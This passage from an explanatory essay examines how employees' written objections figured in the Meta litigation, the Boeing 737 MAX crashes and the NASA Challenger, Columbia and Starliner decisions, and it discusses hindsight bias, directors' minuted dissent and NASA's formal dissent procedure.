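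One internal dispute raised at the Los Angeles trial was about camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Instagram banned them in 2019, and emails showed that policy, communications and well-being staff argued for keeping the ban while they gathered evidence about the effect on teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that people would rightly accuse the company of putting growth ahead of responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, preferred to allow the filters without recommending them to users.

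The separate complaint that a group of states filed in 2023 quotes a reply to Zuckerberg from Margaret Gould Stewart, a design executive. She said she would support his decision but wanted to state "for the record" that she thought it was wrong given the risks. The complaint also says Zuckerberg had written that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. The exchange proves that he received a warning and gave a reason for rejecting it. Two honest jurors could differ on whether he consciously disregarded a risk or simply disagreed about the evidence.

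Meta answered that the plaintiffs in this litigation relied on "cherry-picked quotes" to mislead. That criticism is fair for some of the material. Plaintiffs emphasized a chat in which Meta researchers compared Instagram to a drug and themselves to pushers, which reads at least partly as a joke. The criticism is weaker for the filters, where several senior people wrote considered objections to the person making the decision. Meta could also show jurors the rest of any exchange, and Zuckerberg and Mosseri both testified in Los Angeles.

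Meta's stronger defence there was about causation. Its lawyers argued that the woman's difficulties came from her family life and other causes, and no internal email about teenagers in general could settle whether that was true. New Mexico had an easier case because it accused Meta of deception. The state had to show that Meta's public statements differed from what the company knew, and internal warnings are direct evidence of that.

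In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July. It is contesting the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address the harm (ABC 10 News San Diego's *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health*, 2026).

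The states' case then reached a federal jury in California. A former insider testified that Zuckerberg had ignored internal calls to put children's safety first while publicly praising Meta's safety practices, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. On 26 August Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The settlement is far larger than either verdict, but it meant the jury never decided whether Zuckerberg had ignored the warnings. The internal evidence presumably increased the amount, although nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much.

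### Staff messages about pirated books

Meta employees also objected to how the company obtained books to train its AI models. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey, sued Meta for copyright infringement, and in early 2025 the court unsealed messages about downloading from LibGen, an online library of pirated books. One engineer wrote, "Torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right," referring to downloading files from other users' computers. Another employee thought that using pirated material should be beyond the team's ethical threshold. According to an internal memo, the AI team got approval to use LibGen after someone escalated the matter to "MZ".

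The messages are about as good evidence of knowledge as a plaintiff could hope for. They helped the authors suing Meta add claims late in the case, and Judge Vince Chhabria refused the company's broad request to keep such documents sealed, saying it was trying to avoid bad publicity.

In June 2025 he nonetheless ruled for Meta on the main question, holding that training the models on these authors' books was fair use, which copyright law permits. His chief reasons were that the use was highly transformative and that the authors had not produced evidence of harm to the market for their books. He considered the law unsettled on whether bad faith counts against fair use, but concluded that bad faith would not change the result. The ruling was narrow, and he stressed that authors with better evidence might win a similar case. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed the books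 to other users while downloading them.

The engineers may have been right about the ethics, and even about the downloading, but that did not necessarily help the authors prove that the training was unlawful. Their messages would have mattered much more if the court had found infringement, because a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with a normal maximum of $30,000.

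Another judge in the same court, William Alsup, looked separately at how the AI company Anthropic had acquired its books. Two days before Chhabria's ruling, he found that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Meta's messages would probably have mattered more under Alsup's approach because they were about the downloading.

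### The dissenters who turned out to be wrong

The main objection to this evidence is that every large decision has dissenters, and a trial shows only those who proved right. Launches that go well rarely lead to lawsuits, so few people later read the warnings about them. When a launch goes badly, lawyers search the files for the warning that best matches what happened and ignore the rest.

Recorded objections can badly mislead jurors. Suppose a company makes 1,000 launches, 10 of which cause serious harm, and staff object to 300, including 8 of the harmful ones. A lawyer could truthfully tell jurors that staff had warned the company before 80% of its harmful launches. But an executive who received an objection would have faced a less than 3% chance that the launch would cause serious harm, because 292 of the 300 launches staff objected to did not.

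This doesn't excuse ignoring the objections. On the same figures, a launch with an objection was about nine times as likely to end badly as one without, which is enough to justify spending an afternoon checking the objection. Even if a 3% chance of a bad outcome may not justify cancelling a product, it can easily justify a cheap precaution, such as a second person in the car.

Jurors are supposed to judge the chance of harm as it looked beforehand, and the evidence suggests they do this badly. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave participants essentially the same evidence about whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to guard against a winter flood. One group decided, in a simulated hearing before any flood, whether the city should take the precaution. The other decided, in a simulated trial after a flood, whether the city had been negligent in not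 taking it. Both were told to require the precaution if a flood was more than 10% likely.

Among participants who did not know about the flood, 24% thought the city should pay for the operator. Among those who did, 57% thought the city was negligent for not having done so, and this group also rated the flood as more probable. A further group was warned about hindsight and advised to consider how else things might have turned out, but its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the group that knew about the flood but got no warning.

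Some of the gap in the experiment may come from the setting, because planning a budget is a different task from compensating a victim. Kamin and Rachlinski also did not vary whether an employee had warned the city. A warning might reduce the bias by showing what people thought at the time, or it might make the flood seem even more obvious. Susan and Gary LaBine found a similar effect in 1996 with a case closer to Tumbler Ridge. Participants judged a therapist's handling of a dangerous patient more harshly if they learned that the patient had later turned violent, although the therapist knew the same things in every version.

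Hindsight is less of a worry in the Apple case. Apple had calculated the effect on developers in advance, and the actual effect was close to its estimate, so nobody had to guess afterward how likely a disaster had looked.

### What courts do about hindsight

Judges have several tools, but none directly addresses the missing dissenters. They can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. If one side reads out part of a message, the other can insist on presenting the rest at once when fairness requires it, and since December 2023 a hearsay objection can't prevent this in federal court. Both rules help when a quotation is misleading, but not when it accurately quotes the one employee in twenty who disagreed.

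Federal courts also refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, and a plaintiff could not have used that change to show that one person had been too few. The rule keeps a company from being punished for learning from an accident, but if an employee had proposed the same change before the crash, a plaintiff could still use that proposal.

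Investors who sue for fraud must meet a stricter standard. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), Judge Henry Friendly rejected what he called "fraud by hindsight", meaning the use of later bad outcomes to prove that executives had lied. Since then, plaintiffs have needed specific facts about what executives knew when they spoke. This protects companies from weak claims, but it also makes a dated internal objection more useful to plaintiffs, because it is the kind of fact courts require.

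Leaving the decision to a judge doesn't remove the problem. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) that federal magistrate judges were prone to hindsight bias too. When the same three later tested rulings on whether police had good reason for a search, judges who knew what the police had found ruled much like those who didn't. The detailed case law on searches may have helped them avoid the bias, and there is less case law on when an executive should listen to an engineer.

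A company could answer the selection problem by showing jurors its other internal warnings and how many turned out to be wrong. But a judge may decide that evidence about unrelated launches would distract the jury, and raising those launches gives the company's opponents a reason to demand the files on them too. Most companies could not produce the figures anyway, because they have never counted the mistaken warnings.

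## Dissent in the boardroom and the Boeing 737 MAX case

Unlike most employees, a director can sometimes gain legal protection by putting an objection in writing. American company law makes directors personally liable for certain board decisions, but those who disagreed can escape that liability if they had the company record their dissent.

### Why directors have their dissent minuted

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 174(a) of the Delaware Code makes directors liable if they wilfully or negligently let the company pay an unlawful dividend or buy back shares unlawfully. For six years after the payment, each director can be liable for the full amount plus interest. A director who was absent or disagreed may avoid liability by having a dissent entered in the minutes at the time, or immediately after learning of the decision.

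Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many charters do. But according to an article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, a charter can't excuse them from liability under section 174, whatever their state of mind. A dissent recorded in the minutes can therefore be important protection for a director, though section 174 covers only dividends and share purchases.

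Section 8.24(d) of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that most other states follow in some form, is broader. It treats a director who attends a meeting as having agreed to whatever the board does there. New Hampshire General Court's *Title XXVII Corporations, Associations, and Proprietors of Common Lands* makes an exception for a director who objects at the start to holding the meeting, has a dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gives written notice of either to the person chairing before the meeting ends or to the company immediately afterward. South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* has the same rule, and does not extend the exception to a director who voted in favour.

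Under these rules, a director who argues against a plan in the meeting must also ask for the dissent to go into the minutes. An email a month later would probably be too late, and a private memo to a few fellow directors, like Sutskever's at OpenAI, probably wouldn't count as notice to the company.

### The duty to set up a reporting system

Directors can also be liable for problems they never asked about. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge held that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn whether their company is breaking the law or running into serious danger. They can fail by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and ignoring what comes through it. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

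It became somewhat easier in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. Delaware's supreme court held that a board must be especially rigorous in overseeing risks central to the business. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no schedule for discussing food safety, and its minutes showed no sign of regular discussion.

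Missing minutes can count as evidence because of how these lawsuits start. The claim belongs to the company, and the directors normally decide whether to sue. Shareholders can take over the claim only by stating specific facts suggesting that most of the directors face a substantial risk of liability themselves. They have to do this before discovery, so they rely on their right under section 220 of Delaware's company law to inspect corporate records. If a discussion does not appear in the records the company hands over, the judge may infer that it never took place.

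A board that discussed safety carefully but kept no record may look the same as one that ignored safety. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they could produce to shareholders.

### What Boeing's staff wrote, and who read it

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus jet. The MAX's larger engines tended to tilt the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor measuring the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, so it had a reason to avoid changes that might lead regulators to require that training.

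A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing's staff had expressed several kinds of concern in writing:

| Written | Concern | Who saw it then | When outsiders saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Emails on the difficulty of adding "synthetic airspeed" | A technical pilot and a colleague | January 2020 |
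| Late 2015 | An engineer's question about relying on one sensor | Colleagues | October 2019 |
| November 2016 | Mark Forkner's messages about MCAS in a simulator | One colleague | Prosecutors in February 2019, the regulator in October |
| February to May 2018 | Complaints about faulty simulators | Colleagues | January 2020 |
| June 2018 | Ed Pierson's email about the factory | The 737 programme's general manager | December 2019 |
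| July 2018 | A department's letter about schedule pressure | Senior executives | By January 2021 |
| 2019, after both crashes | Curtis Ewbank's ethics complaint | Boeing, which sent it to the Justice Department | October 2019 |

Ewbank's complaint is the best known of these and the only one written with hindsight. Synthetic airspeed estimates a plane's speed from other measurements, which can help expose a faulty sensor, and Boeing's 787 already had it. Ewbank tried and failed in 2014 to get it added to the MAX, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. He resigned in 2015 and rejoined Boeing in 2018 (AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020)). In his complaint, he wrote that managers had rejected the system twice over cost and pilot training, and that the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had then ended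 the effort for the same reasons, HeraldNet reported. CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019) quotes him as writing that management cared more about "cost and schedule than safety or quality".

The older emails support part of Ewbank's account. In February 2013, a technical pilot warned a colleague that synthetic airspeed would "drastically alter" an emergency checklist, which supports the concern about training. Three of Ewbank's former colleagues also backed his account. It is less clear that synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, suggests that it might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. But the Ethiopian pilots worked out the problem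 without it and still crashed.

The question from late 2015 came closest to identifying the actual fault. An engineer asked whether MCAS made the plane "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is the angle of attack, which the sensor measures). The question reads as a request for information, so anyone searching the files for objections could easily have missed it.

Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, found in November 2016 that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had therefore "unknowingly" lied to the regulators. He then urged the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to leave MCAS out of its report on pilot training. His messages are therefore evidence of what he knew, but hardly a record of dissent. Forkner's lawyers said that he was describing a faulty simulator, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in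 March 2022.

The simulator complaints of 2018 were real objections, but they concerned the training machines and came about a year after the FAA had certified the plane. One employee called the situation "a bloody joke", and another wrote of a plan "which I objected to repeatedly since day 1". Boeing answered that the simulators were working effectively and that the messages dated from early in their service life.

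Pierson, a manager at the MAX factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the programme's general manager, Scott Campbell, on 9 June 2018. He described exhausted workers and extreme pressure to produce planes, and wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Campbell met him five weeks later. Pierson later told Congress that he had suggested pausing production, as the military would, and that Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson retired soon afterward.

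Pierson's warning, like Miller's at Uber, described a troubled operation rather than the fault that investigators later blamed. The two crashes came from the design of MCAS, bad sensor data and poor information for pilots. His complaint fits a later accident better. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Renton had removed it and not refitted its four bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal as required, and investigators could not establish who did it.

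An objection can reach a senior person with its main point obscured. In July 2018, Boeing's test and evaluation department wrote to executives, warning that schedule pressure was eroding safety margins. An employee relations director forwarded the letter to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits, according to the shareholders who later sued.

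In November 2016, Boeing also surveyed employees who checked its planes on the FAA's behalf about pressure at work, and 39% said they had experienced "undue influence". The result could have prompted executives to ask why warnings might not be reaching them, though a survey like this can't identify a specific danger.

### What the directors knew

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and officers in Delaware. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's 2021 opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, addressed whether the suit could go ahead. She took the shareholders' allegations as true, as judges do at that stage, so her account of the board is not a finding of fact.

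According to that account, Boeing's board had no aircraft safety committee and did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. An internal Safety Review Board handled employees' concerns, but its members were middle managers and it had no link to the directors. Some complaints reached senior executives, but none reached the directors.

Pierson has disputed the last point. He told Congress that he wrote to the directors themselves in February 2019, about three weeks before the second crash. If he is right, the board had one more written warning than the lawsuit alleged.

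After the Lion Air crash, Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited a week before emailing the directors, and then told them the fleet was safe. He invited them to an "optional" call on 23 November 2018. Nobody took minutes, so the defendants produced management's talking points for the call. The agenda for the board's regular December meeting allotted five minutes to a legal memo that included the crash.

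Minutes could also hurt the directors. Two weeks before the second crash, the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators finished theirs, and an addendum to the February 2019 minutes recorded the decision.

On 15 March 2019, director Arthur Collins emailed David Calhoun, then the lead director, to propose devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded Calhoun that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company where they had both been directors, had opened with product quality and safety. Collins added that the board had not lost confidence in management and that he didn't think the quality problem was systemic.

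Zurn treated these emails as direct evidence that the directors knew the board should have been monitoring safety. I

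## Engineers' objections at NASA, from Challenger to Starliner

According to the shareholders who sued Boeing, none of the staff complaints about the 737 MAX reached its directors. NASA had a similar problem in 1986 and has spent much of the time since trying to fix it. Inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 found that engineers had objected or tried to. After Columbia, NASA wrote a formal procedure for dissent. It faced a hard test in 2024, when managers and engineers argued for weeks over whether two astronauts could safely come home in Boeing's Starliner capsule.

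### Challenger and the memo that stayed inside Thiokol

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Cold makes the rubber slow to spring back into place, and NASA had never launched a shuttle on such a cold morning.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned about the joints six months earlier. On an earlier flight, gas had burned past one O-ring and damaged the back-up behind it. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in the joints between booster segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to solve the problem. The memo, marked "company private", went to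 Thiokol managers, not to NASA.

Boisjoly's memo correctly identified the part that would fail and the consequence, but it didn't mention temperature. In August, Thiokol set up a team to work on the problem. In October, another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the team's progress with the word "HELP!" because he thought the rest of the company was holding it up.

Temperature became the issue the night before the launch, when 34 people at Thiokol and two NASA centres joined a teleconference. Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts, and the company recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, attacked the reasoning and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the line to confer, and one of them,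 Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, and no engineer had a vote. When Thiokol rejoined the call and reversed its advice, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

NASA wanted the new advice in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it and kept arguing for a delay, so a vice president in Utah signed instead. The fax described the temperature data as inconclusive and did not mention that the engineers still objected.

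President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. It had to reconstruct the teleconference from the charts and witnesses, and might have taken much longer to learn of the argument if McDonald had not interrupted a closed hearing to describe it. Boisjoly gave the commission his memos. The commission found that Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, who made the final decision, did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still opposed it. The Marshall managers had told their own centre's director but not Moore or Aldrich. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the two would have launched if they had known everything.

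A House committee that reviewed the Challenger accident later in 1986 disagreed with the emphasis on poor communication. It thought the basic problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors. This view has some merit, because NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on O-ring damage in August 1985 and kept flying the shuttle.

The engineers could also have made a better case. In the teleconference they relied mostly on flights with O-ring damage, and one of those had launched in warm weather, which made the link to cold look doubtful. The commission later plotted all the flights, using figures that Thiokol and NASA had that night but nobody had charted. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

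The commission recommended a safety office reporting directly to NASA's administrator, because nobody had invited a safety specialist to the teleconference. It also recommended that NASA record the meetings where managers clear a shuttle for launch and oversee its flight. Thiokol took McDonald and Boisjoly off their usual work after they testified. It restored McDonald after members of Congress protested, and he led the redesign of the joint. Boisjoly soon left the company.

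### Columbia and Rocha's unsent email

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Film of the launch showed the impact but not whether it had done any damage. NASA could have asked the military to photograph the wing in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures and eight other missed opportunities to get them.

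Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the impact, made one of the requests. On 21 January he emailed a manager, Paul Shack, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, learned that someone else had already approached the military. She asked several managers, but not the engineers on Rocha's team, whether anyone needed the pictures. She found nobody who would say they were required, and had the request to the military stopped.

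When Rocha heard that the answer was no, he drafted an email calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". In it, he cited the NASA safety posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so." He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and later told ABC News that he had felt too junior to contradict Ham.

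In his email, Rocha was most worried about the heat-resistant tiles near the landing gear, but the foam had broken a panel on the wing's front edge. The photograph he asked for might have shown the actual damage. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned, and all seven astronauts died. The board concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue them if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight.

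NASA had been recording the mission team's meetings, as the Rogers Commission recommended, so the board could read what managers said at the time. On 21 January Ham said of the foam that "there isn't much we can do about it". Rocha raised no objection in those meetings, so the recordings contain none from him.

The board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Normally somebody has to show that a flight is safe, but Rocha's team had to show that this one was unsafe before managers would get the pictures, which the team needed to make its case. Boisjoly had complained of the same reversal on the night before the Challenger launch. The board listed barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion" among the organisational causes of the accident.

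The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to own the technical requirements and decide on any waivers. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted NASA to routinely photograph every shuttle in orbit. This was a smaller change but in some ways a better protection, because nobody would need the courage to ask for images.

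### How a formal dissent works

NASA reorganised in 2005, and its magazine for project managers traces the technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions to the board that investigated the Columbia accident (NASA (2013)). The agency has revised its procedure for dissent several times. In a 2018 decision memo, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), NASA chose to keep the authority's independent funding and to improve the handling of dissent. In 2020 it renamed a "dissenting opinion" a "formal dissent", according to the change log of its governance directive (NASA (2023)).

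The technical authority has three branches: engineering, safety, and health and medicine. People in these branches work alongside a project but answer to a separate chain of command for technical judgements. They are also responsible for guiding a formal dissent through the system, according to training slides from the agency's Goddard centre (NASA (2023)).

Anyone on a NASA team may file a formal dissent. *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of NASA training slides on an early version of the process, defines this as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that the person believes is against NASA's interests, and that matters enough to need a prompt decision from higher management. The slides call a dissent "a big deal", and views such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" don't qualify. The person must also specifically ask for the dissent to be recorded.

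The detailed steps are in the agency's rules for managing space flight projects (NASA), which it last rewrote in 2021, so they applied during the Starliner flight:

1. The two sides write up the dispute together. They set out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. If there is no time to write, the two sides present the case in person and do the paperwork afterward.
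3. The manager who decides must put the decision in writing and give it to the dissenter and to the managers who were notified.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal to the next level, and so on up to NASA's administrator.
5. The decision becomes part of the project's records.

Several of these steps would have helped in 1986. A joint statement of facts might have led someone to plot all the flights, and Aldrich would have learned of the argument if the level above had been notified. The steps would have helped Rocha less. He could have challenged the refusal without jumping the chain of command, because dissents now go up that chain under the rules. But he would still have had to put his name to a dispute with his managers, which he couldn't bring himself to do.

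The procedure also applies only after somebody has taken a position, as does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions. Someone who thinks that a discussion is heading the wrong way, or that managers are ignoring the data, cannot use it until then.

### The argument over Starliner

NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX has done so regularly since 2020. Starliner, Boeing's capsule, had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights. It first carried people on 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams left for a planned stay of about a week.

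As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent eleven weeks studying whether the thrusters would work on the way home, and on 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA at first let the programme that oversees Starliner investigate itself, according to Wattles in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*. In February 2025 it appointed an independent team, which finished its report that November. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December, released the report on 19 February 2026. The report is 312 pages long, draws on 66 interviews for its section on the organisation (The Space Review, *We failed them*) and makes 61 recommendations (Michigan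 Public, 2026).

The report gives three root causes. NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to know the capsule well, Boeing had let the thrusters operate outside the conditions they were qualified for, and the Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it wanted two working suppliers.

During the eleven weeks, it seemed to many staff that programme and Boeing leaders had already decided the crew would return on Starliner. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the passage in which investigators wrote that this impression "created organizational silence". Morrison and Milliken used the term "organizational silence" for the same phenomenon in 2000. One person recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill".

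Some people held back because they thought speaking up would be useless, but the interviews also describe behaviour that would frighten most people. One witness described yelling in meetings, and another said, "It was probably the ugliest environment that I've been in." Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) mentions accounts of people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted. Staff outside Boeing and the programme felt shut out of the data and the discussion, according to Scientific American. The mission meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case one decided the crew's return. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to analyse the data.

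Some of the people interviewed for the report also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers were describing the same problem as Rocha's team more than twenty years after Columbia, even though NASA now had a technical authority.

This was partly because NASA needed Boeing. Officials worried that the company might leave the programme, and the report says that reluctance to challenge Boeing's interpretations contributed to the acceptance of risk, as Roulette reported for Reuters.

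### Whether anyone filed a formal dissent

There were rumours of formal dissents over Starliner in the summer of 2024. About ten days before NASA's decision, officials said there was no agreed plan yet, and so nothing to dissent from. Afterwards, they called the decision unanimous. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, conceded "some tension in the room" but said, "I wouldn't say it was a yelling screaming kind of meeting" (The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*).

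Stich may have been describing one meeting and the witnesses many others, but their accounts are hard to reconcile. Press accounts of the investigators' report describe shouting and silence but mention no formal dissent, so it is unclear whether anyone filed one. If nobody did, the officials' explanation is plausible, because for eleven weeks there was a strong impression of where things were heading but no decision to contest, and the eventual decision went the objectors' way.

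During the Starliner debate, Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, told reporters that he was focused on "combating organizational silence" and that most people wanted more data before deciding. One interviewee later complained of having no "clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", although NASA had a written procedure for almost exactly that. The interviewee may have meant disputes between NASA and Boeing, where a procedure for NASA's own decisions is less useful.

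An engineer can't easily dissent from a waiver without knowing who granted it. Before Starliner's launch, NASA accepted the thruster risk without resolving the heat problem, and the report says this mischaracterised how serious it was. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, could not tell how a requirement that some thrusters tolerate failures had been waived. Before the flight, the panel had asked who was responsible for such choices, and NASA had assured it that everyone understood.

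### What the crew's safe return proves

Managers went ahead in 1986 and 2003 and the crews died, whereas in 2024 they took the cautious course and the crew lived. The report gives some support for crediting the reform. It says that the technical authorities and others felt undervalued or ignored, and that "governance intervention" was needed to get more analysis done before the final decision. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that other parts of NASA "were not in concurrence" with the programme (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). People outside the programme had a recognised say and used it, so the programme could not simply outvote its engineers in a private caucus, as Thiokol's managers did.

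The circumstances were also much kinder, as this comparison shows.

| | Challenger | Columbia | Starliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to settle the question | One evening | About two weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Other option | Wait for warmer weather | A risky rescue by another shuttle | A proven SpaceX capsule |
| Independent voice | No safety specialist on the call | Safety staff present but passive | Technical authorities pressing for analysis |

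Starliner's crew could wait safely in orbit and return on a SpaceX capsule. If NASA had had only a day to decide, or no other capsule to use, the people who expected to be ignored might have been right. According to the report, some managers had worked on the shuttle, which had no such alternative, and may have assumed that accepting the risk was the only way to get the crew back.

The capsule landed safely without Wilmore and Williams, although one of its thrusters failed on the way down. That left a single back-up for one direction of control, and according to the report, losing it too would have killed a crew. The two astronauts would probably have survived the trip, and the objections would then have looked like a false alarm. The investigators judged the argument by what people knew in the summer of 2024, which was probably easier because nobody had died.

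The investigators' evidence has weaknesses too. The witnesses are anonymous, and the interviews began months after NASA had overruled the programme, when people who had opposed it had reason to remember being ignored. A harsh report also suited Isaacman, who published it and blamed his predecessor's leadership. He had paid SpaceX for two private flights and had long criticised Boeing. None of this makes the accounts false, and Boeing said that its own cultural changes "directly align with the findings".

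Because the Starliner crew survived, the flight also nearly went without a formal mishap record. NASA's most serious class, a Type A mishap, covers any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage, and Starliner's cost was over a hundred times that. NASA still did not declare one in 2024, which Isaacman attributed to concern about the programme's reputation. The investigators recommended the label partly so that the flight would go into the agency's mishap database. The safety panel thought an early declaration would also have helped while Starliner was in orbit, by putting the safety office in charge of the investigation and making it clear who was responsible for the decision.

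Starliner has not flown again. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through issues in the report (Spaceflight Now (2026)). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not board it before 2028.

### What a company could copy

A company could adopt most of the written procedure right away. The joint statement of facts seems especially worth copying, because it takes little work and would have improved the objections at Thiokol and probably some of those in the OpenAI cases. A company could also make tests routine, as the Columbia board wanted for photographs, so that no engineer has to fight for them.

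The technical authority is harder for companies to reproduce. NASA can fund it from headquarters and keep it from being responsible for schedules, but a company's chief executive usually controls the safety budget and also answers for the launch date. The authority was useful in the Starliner case because the programme needed other people's agreement. A company would therefore have to give its reviewers the power to delay a product, and many would give them only the right to comment.

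NASA also has no shareholders and sells no product, but this did less to make it cautious than one might expect. It wanted a second supplier badly enough to accept risks to get one, and a company whose rival was about to release something similar would feel more pressure. The engineers at Thiokol already worked under commercial pressure, since NASA was the company's customer.

The biggest difference between NASA and a company may be that NASA published its report. In it, NASA's own staff describe shouting and people keeping quiet, and outsiders can compare their accounts with what officials told reporters in 2024. A company that commissioned such a report would be giving it to anyone suing over the accident, so its lawyers would probably try to keep it privileged, and staff could not count on staying anonymous if questioned. NASA did let its contractor, Boeing, ask for cuts, and Boeing's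 objections account for some of the blacked-out passages. Most of these are in the technical sections, and less is blacked out in the part about people.

NASA's arrangements for handling dissent also depend on who runs the agency. In July 2025, during deep cuts to its budget and staff, nearly 300 current and former employees published a letter called the Voyager Declaration. They objected, among other things, to changes to the technical authority made for reasons other than safety, and said that a culture of silence was returning. Many signed anonymously.

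## Formal dissent programmes in nuclear regulation, auditing and diplomacy

NASA's staff can file a formal dissent only after somebody has taken a position, but staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, can also do so beforehand. They can file a non-concurrence against a draft that a manager has yet to sign, and a differing professional opinion (DPO) against a position the agency has already taken. American auditors must write down disagreements within their team, and US diplomats have had a confidential channel for objecting to policy since 1971.

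Most of the evidence on whether such programmes work comes from the NRC, which has surveyed its staff about them for years.

### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

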